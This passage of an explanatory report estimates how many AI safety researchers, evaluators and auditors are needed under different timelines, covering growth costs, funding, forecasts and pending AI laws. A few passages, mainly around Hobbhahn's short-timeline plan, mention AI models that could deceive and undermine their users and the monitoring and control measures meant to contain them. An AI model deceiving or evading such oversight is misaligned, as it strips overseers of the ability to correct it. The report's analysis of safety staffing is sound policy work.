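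The cause is also uncertain. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* acknowledges that a field might grow because its researchers, after exploring for a while, settled on a fruitful set of ideas. Field size still had an effect after accounting for the passage of time, but this did not rule out that explanation. Stable rankings also don't prove stagnation. One paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and few people would call that field stagnant.

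*The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) presents a simulation in which very rapid growth alone can lead to stagnation. This shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't establish that it operates in real fields. In the study's actual citation data, papers received more citations in their first two years than they used to, which suggests that new work still gets noticed.

AI safety has about a thousand people and publishes around 1,300 conference papers a year. That puts it near the table's first column, for small fields, where rankings still change a lot. It would have to publish about eight times as much to reach the second. However, safety researchers also read general machine learning papers, and the ten conferences in Silva's study accepted about 20,000 of those in 2025, so these researchers may already face the overload of a large field, though their own field did not cause it.

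### Would many small teams avoid the problem?

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) give some support to Woods's plan for hundreds of small organizations. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, they applied the same disruption index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and allowed for subject matter. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 used 65 million items, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

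The result may not apply to AI safety. It held in 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database didn't cover conferences, and many safety researchers publish there or online.

A second finding complicates Woods's argument. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or applicants trying to please them, might be responsible. If so, hundreds of small safety groups that depend on the same few funders could behave much like one large organization.

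Huang and Xie (2026) dispute the basic finding. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, they argue that it comes largely from how D is calculated. Larger teams cite more references, which makes later authors more likely to cite one of those references alongside the paper, and this lowers D. When they randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They also devised a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

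Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, defend the original result, which Wu co-authored. They object that the new measure labels nearly all important work disruptive. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with a negative D, 106 scored positive on the new measure. One reason is that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can't produce a negative score, and most papers cite many obscure works. Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than solo authors to produce work in the bottom 5% of D.

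That last test doesn't settle the question for Woods. It shows that larger teams do more work that strongly develops existing ideas, but it doesn't show that small teams do more of the most disruptive work. Chu and Evans took their disruption scores from Wu, so the argument also casts some doubt on the lower half of their table, but not on the citation rankings in the upper half, which don't depend on those scores.

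### The time of experienced researchers

Supervision is the mechanism whose burden is easiest to estimate. A typical MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If a mentor spends three hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, that takes 36 hours, or about 2% of a working year. The field recovers that time if about one fellow in 55 later does a single year of work as good as the mentor's. Even someone pessimistic about newcomers might accept that estimate, but Habryka could reply that on the hardest problems the true rate is below one in 55.

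New employees need more time than fellows do. Let s be the share of the field that can supervise, m the share of a supervisor's year that each newcomer takes up, and g the number of newcomers each year as a share of the field. Supervisors must then spend this share of their time on newcomers:

q = g × m / s

If a fifth of the field can supervise and each newcomer takes a tenth of a supervisor's year, annual growth of 21% uses about 10% of supervisors' time and growth of 50% uses 25%. The 155% annual growth needed to reach 10,000 people in three years would use 78%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the share of people who can supervise falls when most of the field has just arrived.

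Total output falls if newcomers produce less research than their supervisors give up to supervise them. At 21% growth this is a small risk, and the loss is temporary if newcomers become supervisors themselves. At 155% the most experienced people would do little research of their own for three years, which is close to what Habryka describes. They can prevent this by refusing to take on more people, as many employers already do. A shortage of supervision is therefore more likely to limit growth than to make it harmful, unless funders or managers press organizations to hire anyway.

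### Trained people who move to capabilities work

Efforts to recruit and train safety researchers also produce some people who end up making AI more capable. In one forum discussion, a participant guessed that these efforts produce one capabilities researcher for every 10 to 50 safety researchers, with 20 as a best guess, but didn't really trust the numbers. Another expected more than one for every 10. Others knew people who had gone into capabilities work because they couldn't or wouldn't find a safety job. Someone at MATS later put the ratio among its alumni at eight in safety roles for each one in capabilities.

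Surveys of MATS alumni give a lower rate. Richards reports that in early to mid-2024, 78% of 72 respondents did alignment research and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists three people in capabilities work, two of whom were not in the original statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of training a model. Counting all three, there were about 19 alumni in alignment research for each one in capabilities. However, only 46% of eligible alumni answered, and those who had left the field were probably less likely to respond. MATS warns of a similar bias in its 2025 survey of 123 alumni.

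Whether field-building does net harm depends on these numbers and on how much damage each capabilities researcher does. Suppose field-building produces L capabilities researchers per safety researcher, and each capabilities researcher does as much harm as h safety researchers do good. The net benefit per safety researcher trained is then 1 − hL, which is negative when L is greater than 1/h.

| Harm per capabilities researcher (h) | L = 1/20 | L = 1/8 | L = 1 |
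|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1.00 | +0.99 | +0.95 |
| 1 | +0.95 | +0.88 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −9 |

Participants in these discussions thought field-building would break even at 10, 20 or even 100 ordinary capabilities researchers per safety researcher, which means an h of 0.1 or less. Carey's model implies something similar, because its break-even point is the world's existing ratio of capabilities to safety researchers, which is between 3 and 333 to one by published counts. By any of these figures, a leakage of one in eight is easily worth accepting.

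Habryka would dispute the labels, because he thinks many people who enter the field end up doing capabilities research and calling it alignment. If that were true of half of the eight MATS alumni in safety roles, the ratio would be four safety researchers to five in capabilities, which is still well short of the break-even points above.

The averages leave out a more serious possibility. The person at MATS noted that earlier field-building led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought it had probably been strongly net negative if these companies count. A founder could have an h in the thousands, enough to outweigh a whole program's graduates. Another participant replied that anyone who counts the companies must count the benefits just as broadly, such as a public record of early warnings about AI. A third expected the effect to be much smaller in future,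 since AI now attracts huge interest and money anyway. This last reply seems right for ordinary trainees, who add little to an industry this large, but it is less reassuring about the rare trainee who starts a company.

### Money arriving faster than people to spend it

Most of the exchange between Habryka and Woods concerned a field with little money, but funding rose sharply in 2026. For the nine funders with estimates for both years, the figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, the largest, accounts for about $1 billion of the 2026 total. At $300,000 per person, $1.8 billion would pay for about 6,000 people, over five times McAleese's 2025 count, though funders also pay for computing power, policy work and much else.

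Few people direct this money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), JulianHazell put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. lukeprog, who heads a team at Coefficient Giving, wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The organization often hires fewer people than planned in a round, partly because managers' time is also scarce.

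Readers doubted that grantmakers were the bottleneck. One estimated 28 safety workers per grantmaker, which didn't seem like many. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organizations he thought could each use another $10 million well. lukeprog replied that much of the work now consists of identifying gaps, designing projects to fill them and finding founders. That makes conformity a more realistic worry, because one funder chooses many of the new projects and supplies more than half of the listed money.

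The most direct sign of slipping standards comes from the same discussion, where Hazell wrote in June 2026 that funders seemed to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier, while stressing that this was a subjective impression. Even if vetting has become less rigorous, the quality of the resulting research may not have changed. *AI safety undervalues founders* suggests that funders could slow growth by withholding grants as a last resort, but they would first have to notice that growth was doing damage, which is harder when they check grants less carefully.

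### What growth would the critics accept?

Habryka thinks anyone who builds a large movement should have a plan for protecting it from corruption and capture, and he is happy for them to go ahead if they do. He hasn't named an acceptable growth rate. He would feel better about AI safety if it had formal membership, journals or something like courts. Without them, he leans towards thinking that the field should have grown less. He isn't against spending money on the field, since in 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, a fund expected to give away $20 million that year.

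At the other extreme, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* recommends growth of 50% a year. By the supervision figures above, experienced researchers would then spend a quarter of their time supervising, compared with a tenth at the recent growth rate of about 21%. Habryka's objection is much stronger against growth above 100% a year, because supervision would then take more than half their time.

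## How short timelines change the number needed

How large the safety field can become depends heavily on how long it can keep growing. In late 2026, several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines, their estimates of how long AI will take to match the best human researchers or experts.

The most detailed of these forecasts is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI without any human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

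A report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated several trends. Improvement in AI's research skill pointed to July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates pointed to late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. Several of the methods depend on data from one company, so the agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems.

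Two founders of DeepMind have made similar forecasts. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and gave 65% as a provisional estimate. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published in late November, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because automating AI research is a much smaller step than automating all work. On a question both answered, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They differ mainly on whether AI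 systems could speed up AI research enormously with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence that they could is still too weak.

### The demand formula

Suppose the remaining safety work takes W researcher-years, T years remain to do it, and a newcomer needs L years to become useful. Someone who starts today contributes T − L years of work. The number of newcomers who can finish in time is therefore

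N = W / (T − L)

The table shows N for 5,000 researcher-years of work. The columns are for an experienced engineer or scientist who needs three months to adapt, a newcomer who needs a year, and a person who needs three years of study first.

| Time remaining (T) | L = 3 months | L = 1 year | L = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 510 | 560 | 710 |
| 3 years | 1,800 | 2,500 | no number is enough |
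| 18 months | 4,000 | 10,000 | no number is enough |
| 1 year | 6,700 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The figure of 5,000 researcher-years of remaining work is only an illustration. If alignment is 10% to 20% done after 10,000 researcher-years, as one estimate suggests, then 40,000 to 90,000 researcher-years remain, and every headcount in the table rises by a factor of 8 to 18. The headcount still depends on T in the same way. With ten years left, training time hardly matters, but the number of people needed grows without limit as T falls towards L. Once T reaches L, new people can't contribute.

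The formula treats everyone as a newcomer, which overstates the need because people already in the field can work the whole time. If N₀ of them do, the number of additional people is

N = (W − N₀T) / (T − L)

With W = 5,000, McAleese's 604 technical FTEs and a training time of one year, the field needs about 1,600 more people if three years remain and about 8,200 if 18 months remain. If ten years remain, it needs no more people, because the existing staff would supply 6,040 researcher-years. Someone who accepts both W = 5,000 and Erdil's median of 2040 therefore has no reason to expand the field. Training more people also wouldn't help if the deadline is less than a year away, because they wouldn't finish in time. On this arithmetic, large-scale training makes sense only between those extremes, or if W is much larger than 5,000.

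Hiring late also costs more. At $300,000 per person per year, employing 10,000 people for 18 months costs $4.5 billion, while 560 people could do the same amount of useful work over ten years for about $1.7 billion. In the 18-month case, two-thirds of the money pays for training.

When T is close to L, a small change in the forecast greatly changes the number of researchers needed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. If we set the deadline at the end of 2028 in August and at the end of 2027 in November, the number of newcomers needed rises from about 3,600 to about 36,000, too fast for any recruitment program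 to plan around.

Planning around an average date doesn't work either. Suppose the time remaining is equally likely to be one year or ten. The average is five and a half years, for which the formula gives about 1,100 newcomers. They would do twice the necessary work if ten years remain and none of it if only one does. It makes more sense to prepare for the two cases separately, by training some people in case there is time and finding others who can start now in case there isn't.

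### A crash program or fewer trainees

This arithmetic can support two opposite policies. One is a crash program, an emergency effort that multiplies staff and money within months or a few years. To work on a short timeline, it would have to move experienced people into safety research immediately. The obvious candidates are capabilities researchers at the frontier developers, who already know how the models work and have access to them.

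Four of these developers have an estimated 7,300 people outside safety and sales. If a third of them moved to safety and took three months to adapt, they would supply about 3,000 researcher-years in 18 months. The existing 604 would add another 900, bringing the total to nearly 80% of the 5,000. This estimate is optimistic, because many of the 7,300 aren't researchers. But unlike any other kind of recruitment, reassigning capabilities researchers also slows down work on capabilities, which makes T longer.

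The three-month figure is plausible for engineering, since some of the machine learning consultancies in the 2025 trial did well on an unfamiliar safety task within days. But someone else had designed the task. The field's few experienced research leads, who are already short of time, would have to decide what 2,400 transferred researchers should work on.

The opposite policy is to stop training juniors and give the money, computing power and support staff to researchers who are already productive. Its best argument is the cost of supervision. Suppose a newcomer takes up m years of a supervisor's time and then works at a fraction v of the supervisor's rate. Training that person is worthwhile only if

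v × (T − L) > m

If m is a tenth of a year and v is 0.3, the newcomer has to do at least four months of useful work to make up for the supervisor's time. If training takes a year, that requires a timeline of at least 16 months. Most dates in 2027 are too early for this, but a date in 2030 leaves more than enough time.

Closing the training programs would be hard to undo if the forecasts proved wrong. Even Kokotajlo allows that full automation of AI research might not come until 2028 or 2029, and Erdil thinks the field probably has more than a decade. Many trainees have also completed most of their training, so the fellows who finish in 2026 have less of L ahead of them than a university student who has just heard of the subject. On a one-year timeline, finding posts for the best of these fellows is worth more than recruiting beginners, and it is still useful if the timeline is long. Because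 forecasters disagree so much, cutting all junior training looks like a mistake, but shifting towards people who can contribute within months seems sensible.

### What the published plans assume

Published plans for short timelines usually specify the time available and who will cooperate, but leave the number of people vague. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible responses by the political will they require. More political will allows more time for safety work. The last column below shows the demand formula's results for these times, again assuming 5,000 researcher-years and a year of training.

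| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Newcomers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | 560 |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 2,500 for three years; no number is enough for one |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | no number is enough |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | little or none | no number is enough |

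Existing staff also could not carry out Plan C if the work took 5,000 researcher-years. A company with 200 safety researchers, the number in Olson's tally for OpenAI, would get 33 researcher-years from a two-month lead and 150 from a nine-month one. The plan is therefore to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, and human staff only have to make that handover safe enough.

Plan D needs the fewest people because it gives them the least to work with. *Ten people on the inside* discusses different levels of resources and support that safety work might get at AI companies, and its title suggests how small the team could be at the low end. Ten people working for nine months supply seven and a half researcher-years. A number like this describes how many people a reluctant company would tolerate, which could be far fewer than the problem requires.

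Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, set out a more practical plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). He assumes that AI could replace a top researcher by 2027, that developers will accept a delay of no more than three months, and that there will be no major scientific breakthroughs in alignment. His two minimum goals are to keep developers' model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from being stolen, and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research can't deceive and undermine the people using it.

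He gives priority to monitoring models' actions and written reasoning, limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can cause, evaluations, and security. He ranks fundamental research in areas such as interpretability lower because he considers it too risky a bet with two or three years left. He wants every AI company to have a full team just for building and running monitors, and about 100 times as much work on controlling untrustworthy models as Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed the approach, had been doing.

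Hobbhahn doesn't give a total, but a rough estimate is 600 people, if six developers each had five teams of 20 working on monitoring, control, the study of deception, evaluations and security. That is about as many as McAleese counts in the whole technical field, and they would all have to work inside the companies. Larger teams could easily double or triple the number. One reader objected that the plan assumes governments won't act in time. A plan that relied on governments would need more people who can brief officials, prepare for emergencies and work out how to verify agreements, and fewer who can build monitors.

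*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings, a race and a slowdown. In the slowdown, experienced alignment researchers from outside join the leading AI project, and the developer returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending to show how things could go better from roughly the same starting point, not as a recommendation. It illustrates how a crash program might begin, but it isn't evidence that the available researchers would be enough.

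### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Advocates of a crash program can point to the Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb about three years after the US Army took charge, and to Apollo, which put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Both employed enormous numbers of people, but only a small share were researchers.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
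| Peak staff | about 129,000 in June 1944 | about 410,000 in the mid-1960s, for NASA as a whole |
| What most of them did | about 125,000 built or ran plants | about nine in ten worked for contractors, largely in industry |
| Speed of growth | Los Alamos went from 3,500 to 5,700 residents in 1944, including families | contractor staff went from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, or about 60% a year |
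| Goal | a bomb that explodes | land a person on the Moon and bring them back |

The laboratory at Los Alamos is a better comparison than the whole Manhattan Project because safety research has no equivalent of the uranium plants. The laboratory's population grew by 63% in 1944. The technical safety field would have to grow by 155% a year to reach 10,000 people in three years, far faster than either historical example in the table.

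Los Alamos also shows how badly an expert can misjudge the staff required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, first thought that 50 scientists and 50 technicians could do the work. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, tripled the figure to 300. By the end of 1943, the town had some 3,500 residents. Even if most were relatives and support staff, the original estimate was far too low. Oppenheimer also knew much more about what a bomb required than anyone knows about what alignment requires.

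Training at Los Alamos took only weeks because the laboratory recruited established physicists and chemists, often in whole groups from the same university. In April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber briefed the first arrivals in five lectures. A crash program in AI safety could train people nearly as fast only for work that someone can explain to a good machine learning researcher just as quickly.

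The project did have to solve a serious, unexpected problem. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the gun-like design the laboratory had planned. Oppenheimer reorganized the staff around a different method, which used explosives to compress the plutonium, and they tested a working bomb within a year. So a concentrated effort can overcome a scientific obstacle as well as speed up routine engineering. But the researchers knew exactly what the explosives had to do, and they could fire test charges and measure how far the results fell short.

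Alignment researchers have no agreed test like that for AI much smarter than people, and no agreed plan to divide among new staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed with the departing researcher's criticism and said the company had no plan yet. Without a plan, a crash program would have to spend part of its time finding one, and a few good lead researchers might do that as fast as 10,000 people. The historical projects are better precedents for monitoring, security and evaluation, where managers can specify the task and check the result.

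### Brooks's law

The best-known warning about late hiring is Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, stated it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Newcomers need training from people who would otherwise be working, the team has to divide the tasks again, and more people have to keep each other informed. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so growing from three people to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten.

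In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, which leaves 9 person-months of work and two months to do it. Their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working, so five trained people start the fourth month with 7 person-months of work left.

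If that were the only extra work, they would finish after 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five. The new people delay the project only if dividing the work again and testing the result adds more than 3 person-months. Brooks called his own law an outrageous oversimplification. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later simulated software projects and concluded that adding people late always raises the cost but doesn't always delay completion.

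Brooks's law is a reasonable warning for a developer that has a lead of a few months and wants to expand one safety team, but it is a much weaker argument about the whole field. The 604 people in McAleese's count form about 182,000 pairs, and almost none of those pairs need to coordinate, because the people work on separate projects at 67 organizations. A new group with its own experienced leader takes little time from anyone else. Transferring whole teams, as Los Alamos did, avoids many of the delays in Brooks's example, since the members already know how to work together.

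### Work that needs years in sequence

Some research takes a long time however many people work on it. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI distinguished parallel research from serial research. Many people can do parallel research at the same time, for example by testing a model for a hundred different kinds of bad behavior. In serial research, each step depends on the one before, as when one person or a small group has to develop a theory over several years. Soares worried especially about using up serial time, because money and recruitment can't replace it.

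Suppose the serial part takes S years and the parallel part takes P researcher-years. If the parallel work can't begin until the serial work is finished, then, ignoring training time, the number of people needed is

N = P / (T − S)

This has the same form as the demand formula, with S in place of L. For P = 5,000 and S = 5, the field needs 1,000 people if ten years remain, or only about 500 if both parts can proceed at the same time. In either case, no number of people is enough if less than five years remain. Experienced researchers can make L very small, but they can't shorten S that way unless they find a shorter route to the answer.

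People disagree about how much alignment work must be done in sequence, and their views largely follow how hard they think the problem is. Most of Hobbhahn's highest-priority tasks can be split among teams, which is one reason they suit a short timeline. Yudkowsky and Wentworth expect the decisive progress to come from deep theoretical work, which is much harder to split. But some practical work must also be done in sequence. Hobbhahn doubts that companies could put in place the strictest recommended security within two or three years. Some security measures take years to develop, so a company that will need them in 2028 has to start before the need is obvious.

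Slow research can still be useful when timelines are short. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a very incomplete research agenda could guide the AI systems that later take over alignment research. On this view, a theorist with a ten-year project and two years left should write down the problem and the partial results clearly enough for an AI to continue. This is a good reason to keep some theorists at work, but only if those AI systems are trustworthy and people can tell whether the systems' work is any good.

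Some safety work may also have to wait until sufficiently capable models exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a researcher-year in 2023 was a poor substitute for one in 2027. The field would then need more people in the final years than a calculation that spreads W evenly over the years suggests.

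### Slowing development instead of adding people

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now wants developers to improve their models more slowly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time for alignment. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries.

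Under the demand formula, such a delay reduces the need for recruits much more when the timeline is short. With 5,000 researcher-years of work, a year of training and 18 months left, the field needs 10,000 newcomers. One extra year reduces this to about 3,300, and two extra years reduce it to 2,000. If ten years remained instead, one extra year would reduce the number only from about 560 to 500.

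Halving the pace of progress turns 18 months into three years and cuts the number of newcomers needed by three-quarters, from 10,000 to 2,500. Training takes a year in both cases, so each newcomer has two years to work instead of six months. Delay is also the only remedy for work that has to happen in sequence. This is consistent with the response of Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027 and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

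A delay helps only if it applies to whichever developer would otherwise reach the critical level first. If one company stops and a competitor six months behind continues, the world gains at most six months. Anthropic has committed to the first step, outside evaluators, but that alone doesn't slow anyone down. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his November follow-up to the essay, proposes principles for legislation.

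In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to the original essay, but he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Enforcement is another difficulty. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection is strongest against a permanent ban on all training. A temporary limit on the few companies with the largest computing clusters would need less monitoring, though it would become harder to maintain as smaller developers caught up.

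Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. If governments and companies will tolerate only a limited delay, the best time to pause is when models are capable enough to study and people can still act on the results. Amodei thinks that time has come. Someone who expects full automation around 2040 could reasonably prefer to pause later, but someone who expects it in 2027 has little time to wait for more evidence.

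The way developers announce a delay affects how many people it can replace. If they commit to a full year in advance, organizations can hire people who need several months of training and start projects that take most of the year. If they instead announce a four-month pause and stretch it to a year with two last-minute extensions, managers who expect each extension to be the last will choose short projects and people who can already do the work.

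## The staff that mandatory evaluation, audit and oversight would require

Someone has to enforce rules on AI development, including any limit on its pace. Forecasters can therefore make another kind of estimate by listing the tasks that laws create and adding up the time they take. The result doesn't depend on how hard alignment is or on when AI will match human researchers. It is also narrower than the targets discussed so far, because a country could have enough staff to enforce every rule even if nobody knew how to align a model.

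Laws can require evaluations and also audits, which are outside checks of whether a developer follows the law or its own stated safety rules. Developers' own staff, outside auditors or regulators can do the work these laws require, and most of the laws passed so far leave it to developers.

### What the laws in force require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and has had the power to fine them since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, but the Act doesn't require it to test every model.

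California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks and to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to the law, explains that because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The guide adds that California will need to strengthen the organizations that do this checking.

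New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Its original draft would have made companies hire outside auditors, but that clause was removed before the governor signed the law (Irwin 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*).

Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, is the strictest of these state laws. It requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, but the auditors only check whether companies keep their own promises. If four to nine developers each need one audit a year, and each audit takes 12 to 60 person-months, the law creates work for only 4 to 45 full-time auditors outside the companies.

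A voluntary agreement will create demand for auditors sooner. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, so it is unclear how much auditing the six contracts would involve.

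### Bills that would need more people

Several bills pending in December 2026 would create much more work. Massachusetts legislators are negotiating the final text of the Mass Wins Act, which would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of each model's catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system.

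*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that evaluate and audit developers.

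The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Testing before internal use adds work, because companies may use many models they never release. Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, told Irwin that the government would do some of the evaluation while independent organizations build up their staff. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

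Other proposals show how much the details affect staffing. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have scaled the requirements to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill calls for "periodic" evaluations, which would need a third as many people if they were done once a year instead of every four months.

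| Rule | Status | Who tests or audits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force, with fines since August 2026 | developers test; the AI Office may test too |
| California SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | developers; state bodies check their claims |
| New York RAISE Act | in force from January 2027 | developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | audits from 2028 | outside auditors, yearly |
| White House accord | voluntary, auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | outside auditors and an internal team |
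| Mass Wins Act | in negotiation | outside auditors yearly, outside evaluators every four months |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | bills in Congress | independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government evaluators inside companies |

### Who could do this work now

The UK AI Security Institute has said it has more than 100 technical staff, twice as many as McAleese counted in 2025. The EU AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but these include lawyers, economists and administrators, and much of the office's work is unrelated to testing frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is probably much smaller. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, which would pay for about 33 people at $300,000 each, though the center may have grown since.

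METR had 35 people in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would ideally make the team many times larger and could raise the money, but there weren't enough suitable people. A Chinese account of that interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), says METR offered salaries of up to $503,000. A METR researcher said he would be very happy if the field's talent grew tenfold. Tenfold growth would mean about 6,000 people by McAleese's technical count, but the researcher was expressing a wish, not estimating how many people evaluation requires.

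METR's pay offers fit Barnes's account. An older METR vacancy notice gave a range of $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. By March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) offered $285,548 to $503,116. The bottom of the range was 59% higher and the top 20% higher, although the two notices may describe different jobs. In another notice, METR offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. A shortage of candidates could explain these offers, but so could a nonprofit's need to compete for staff with companies that also offer shares.

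Vacancies are a poor measure of how many people METR wants. 80,000 Hours' careers page *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* listed four open roles at METR, far fewer than it would need to make its team many times larger. But an employer may hire several people for one role, or may not advertise posts it doesn't expect to fill.

Close oversight could quickly exhaust this supply. Irwin reports that, under an October 2026 arrangement, six METR staff were to get employee-like access to a developer. The same arrangement at all six companies in the White House accord would take 36 people, one more than METR had in August.

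### Counting the tasks

There are few official or think-tank estimates of how many staff an AI regulator needs. Researchers who compared audits in nine industries looked at the size of other regulators and thought that an AI regulator for a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees. One way to check this estimate is to count the tasks the regulator would have to do.

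The number of full-time evaluators is

E = D × M × P / 12

where D is the number of developers, M is the number of major evaluations per developer each year, and P is the number of person-months each evaluation takes. For example, if five developers each need two evaluations a year and each evaluation takes 12 person-months, the work needs ten full-time people.

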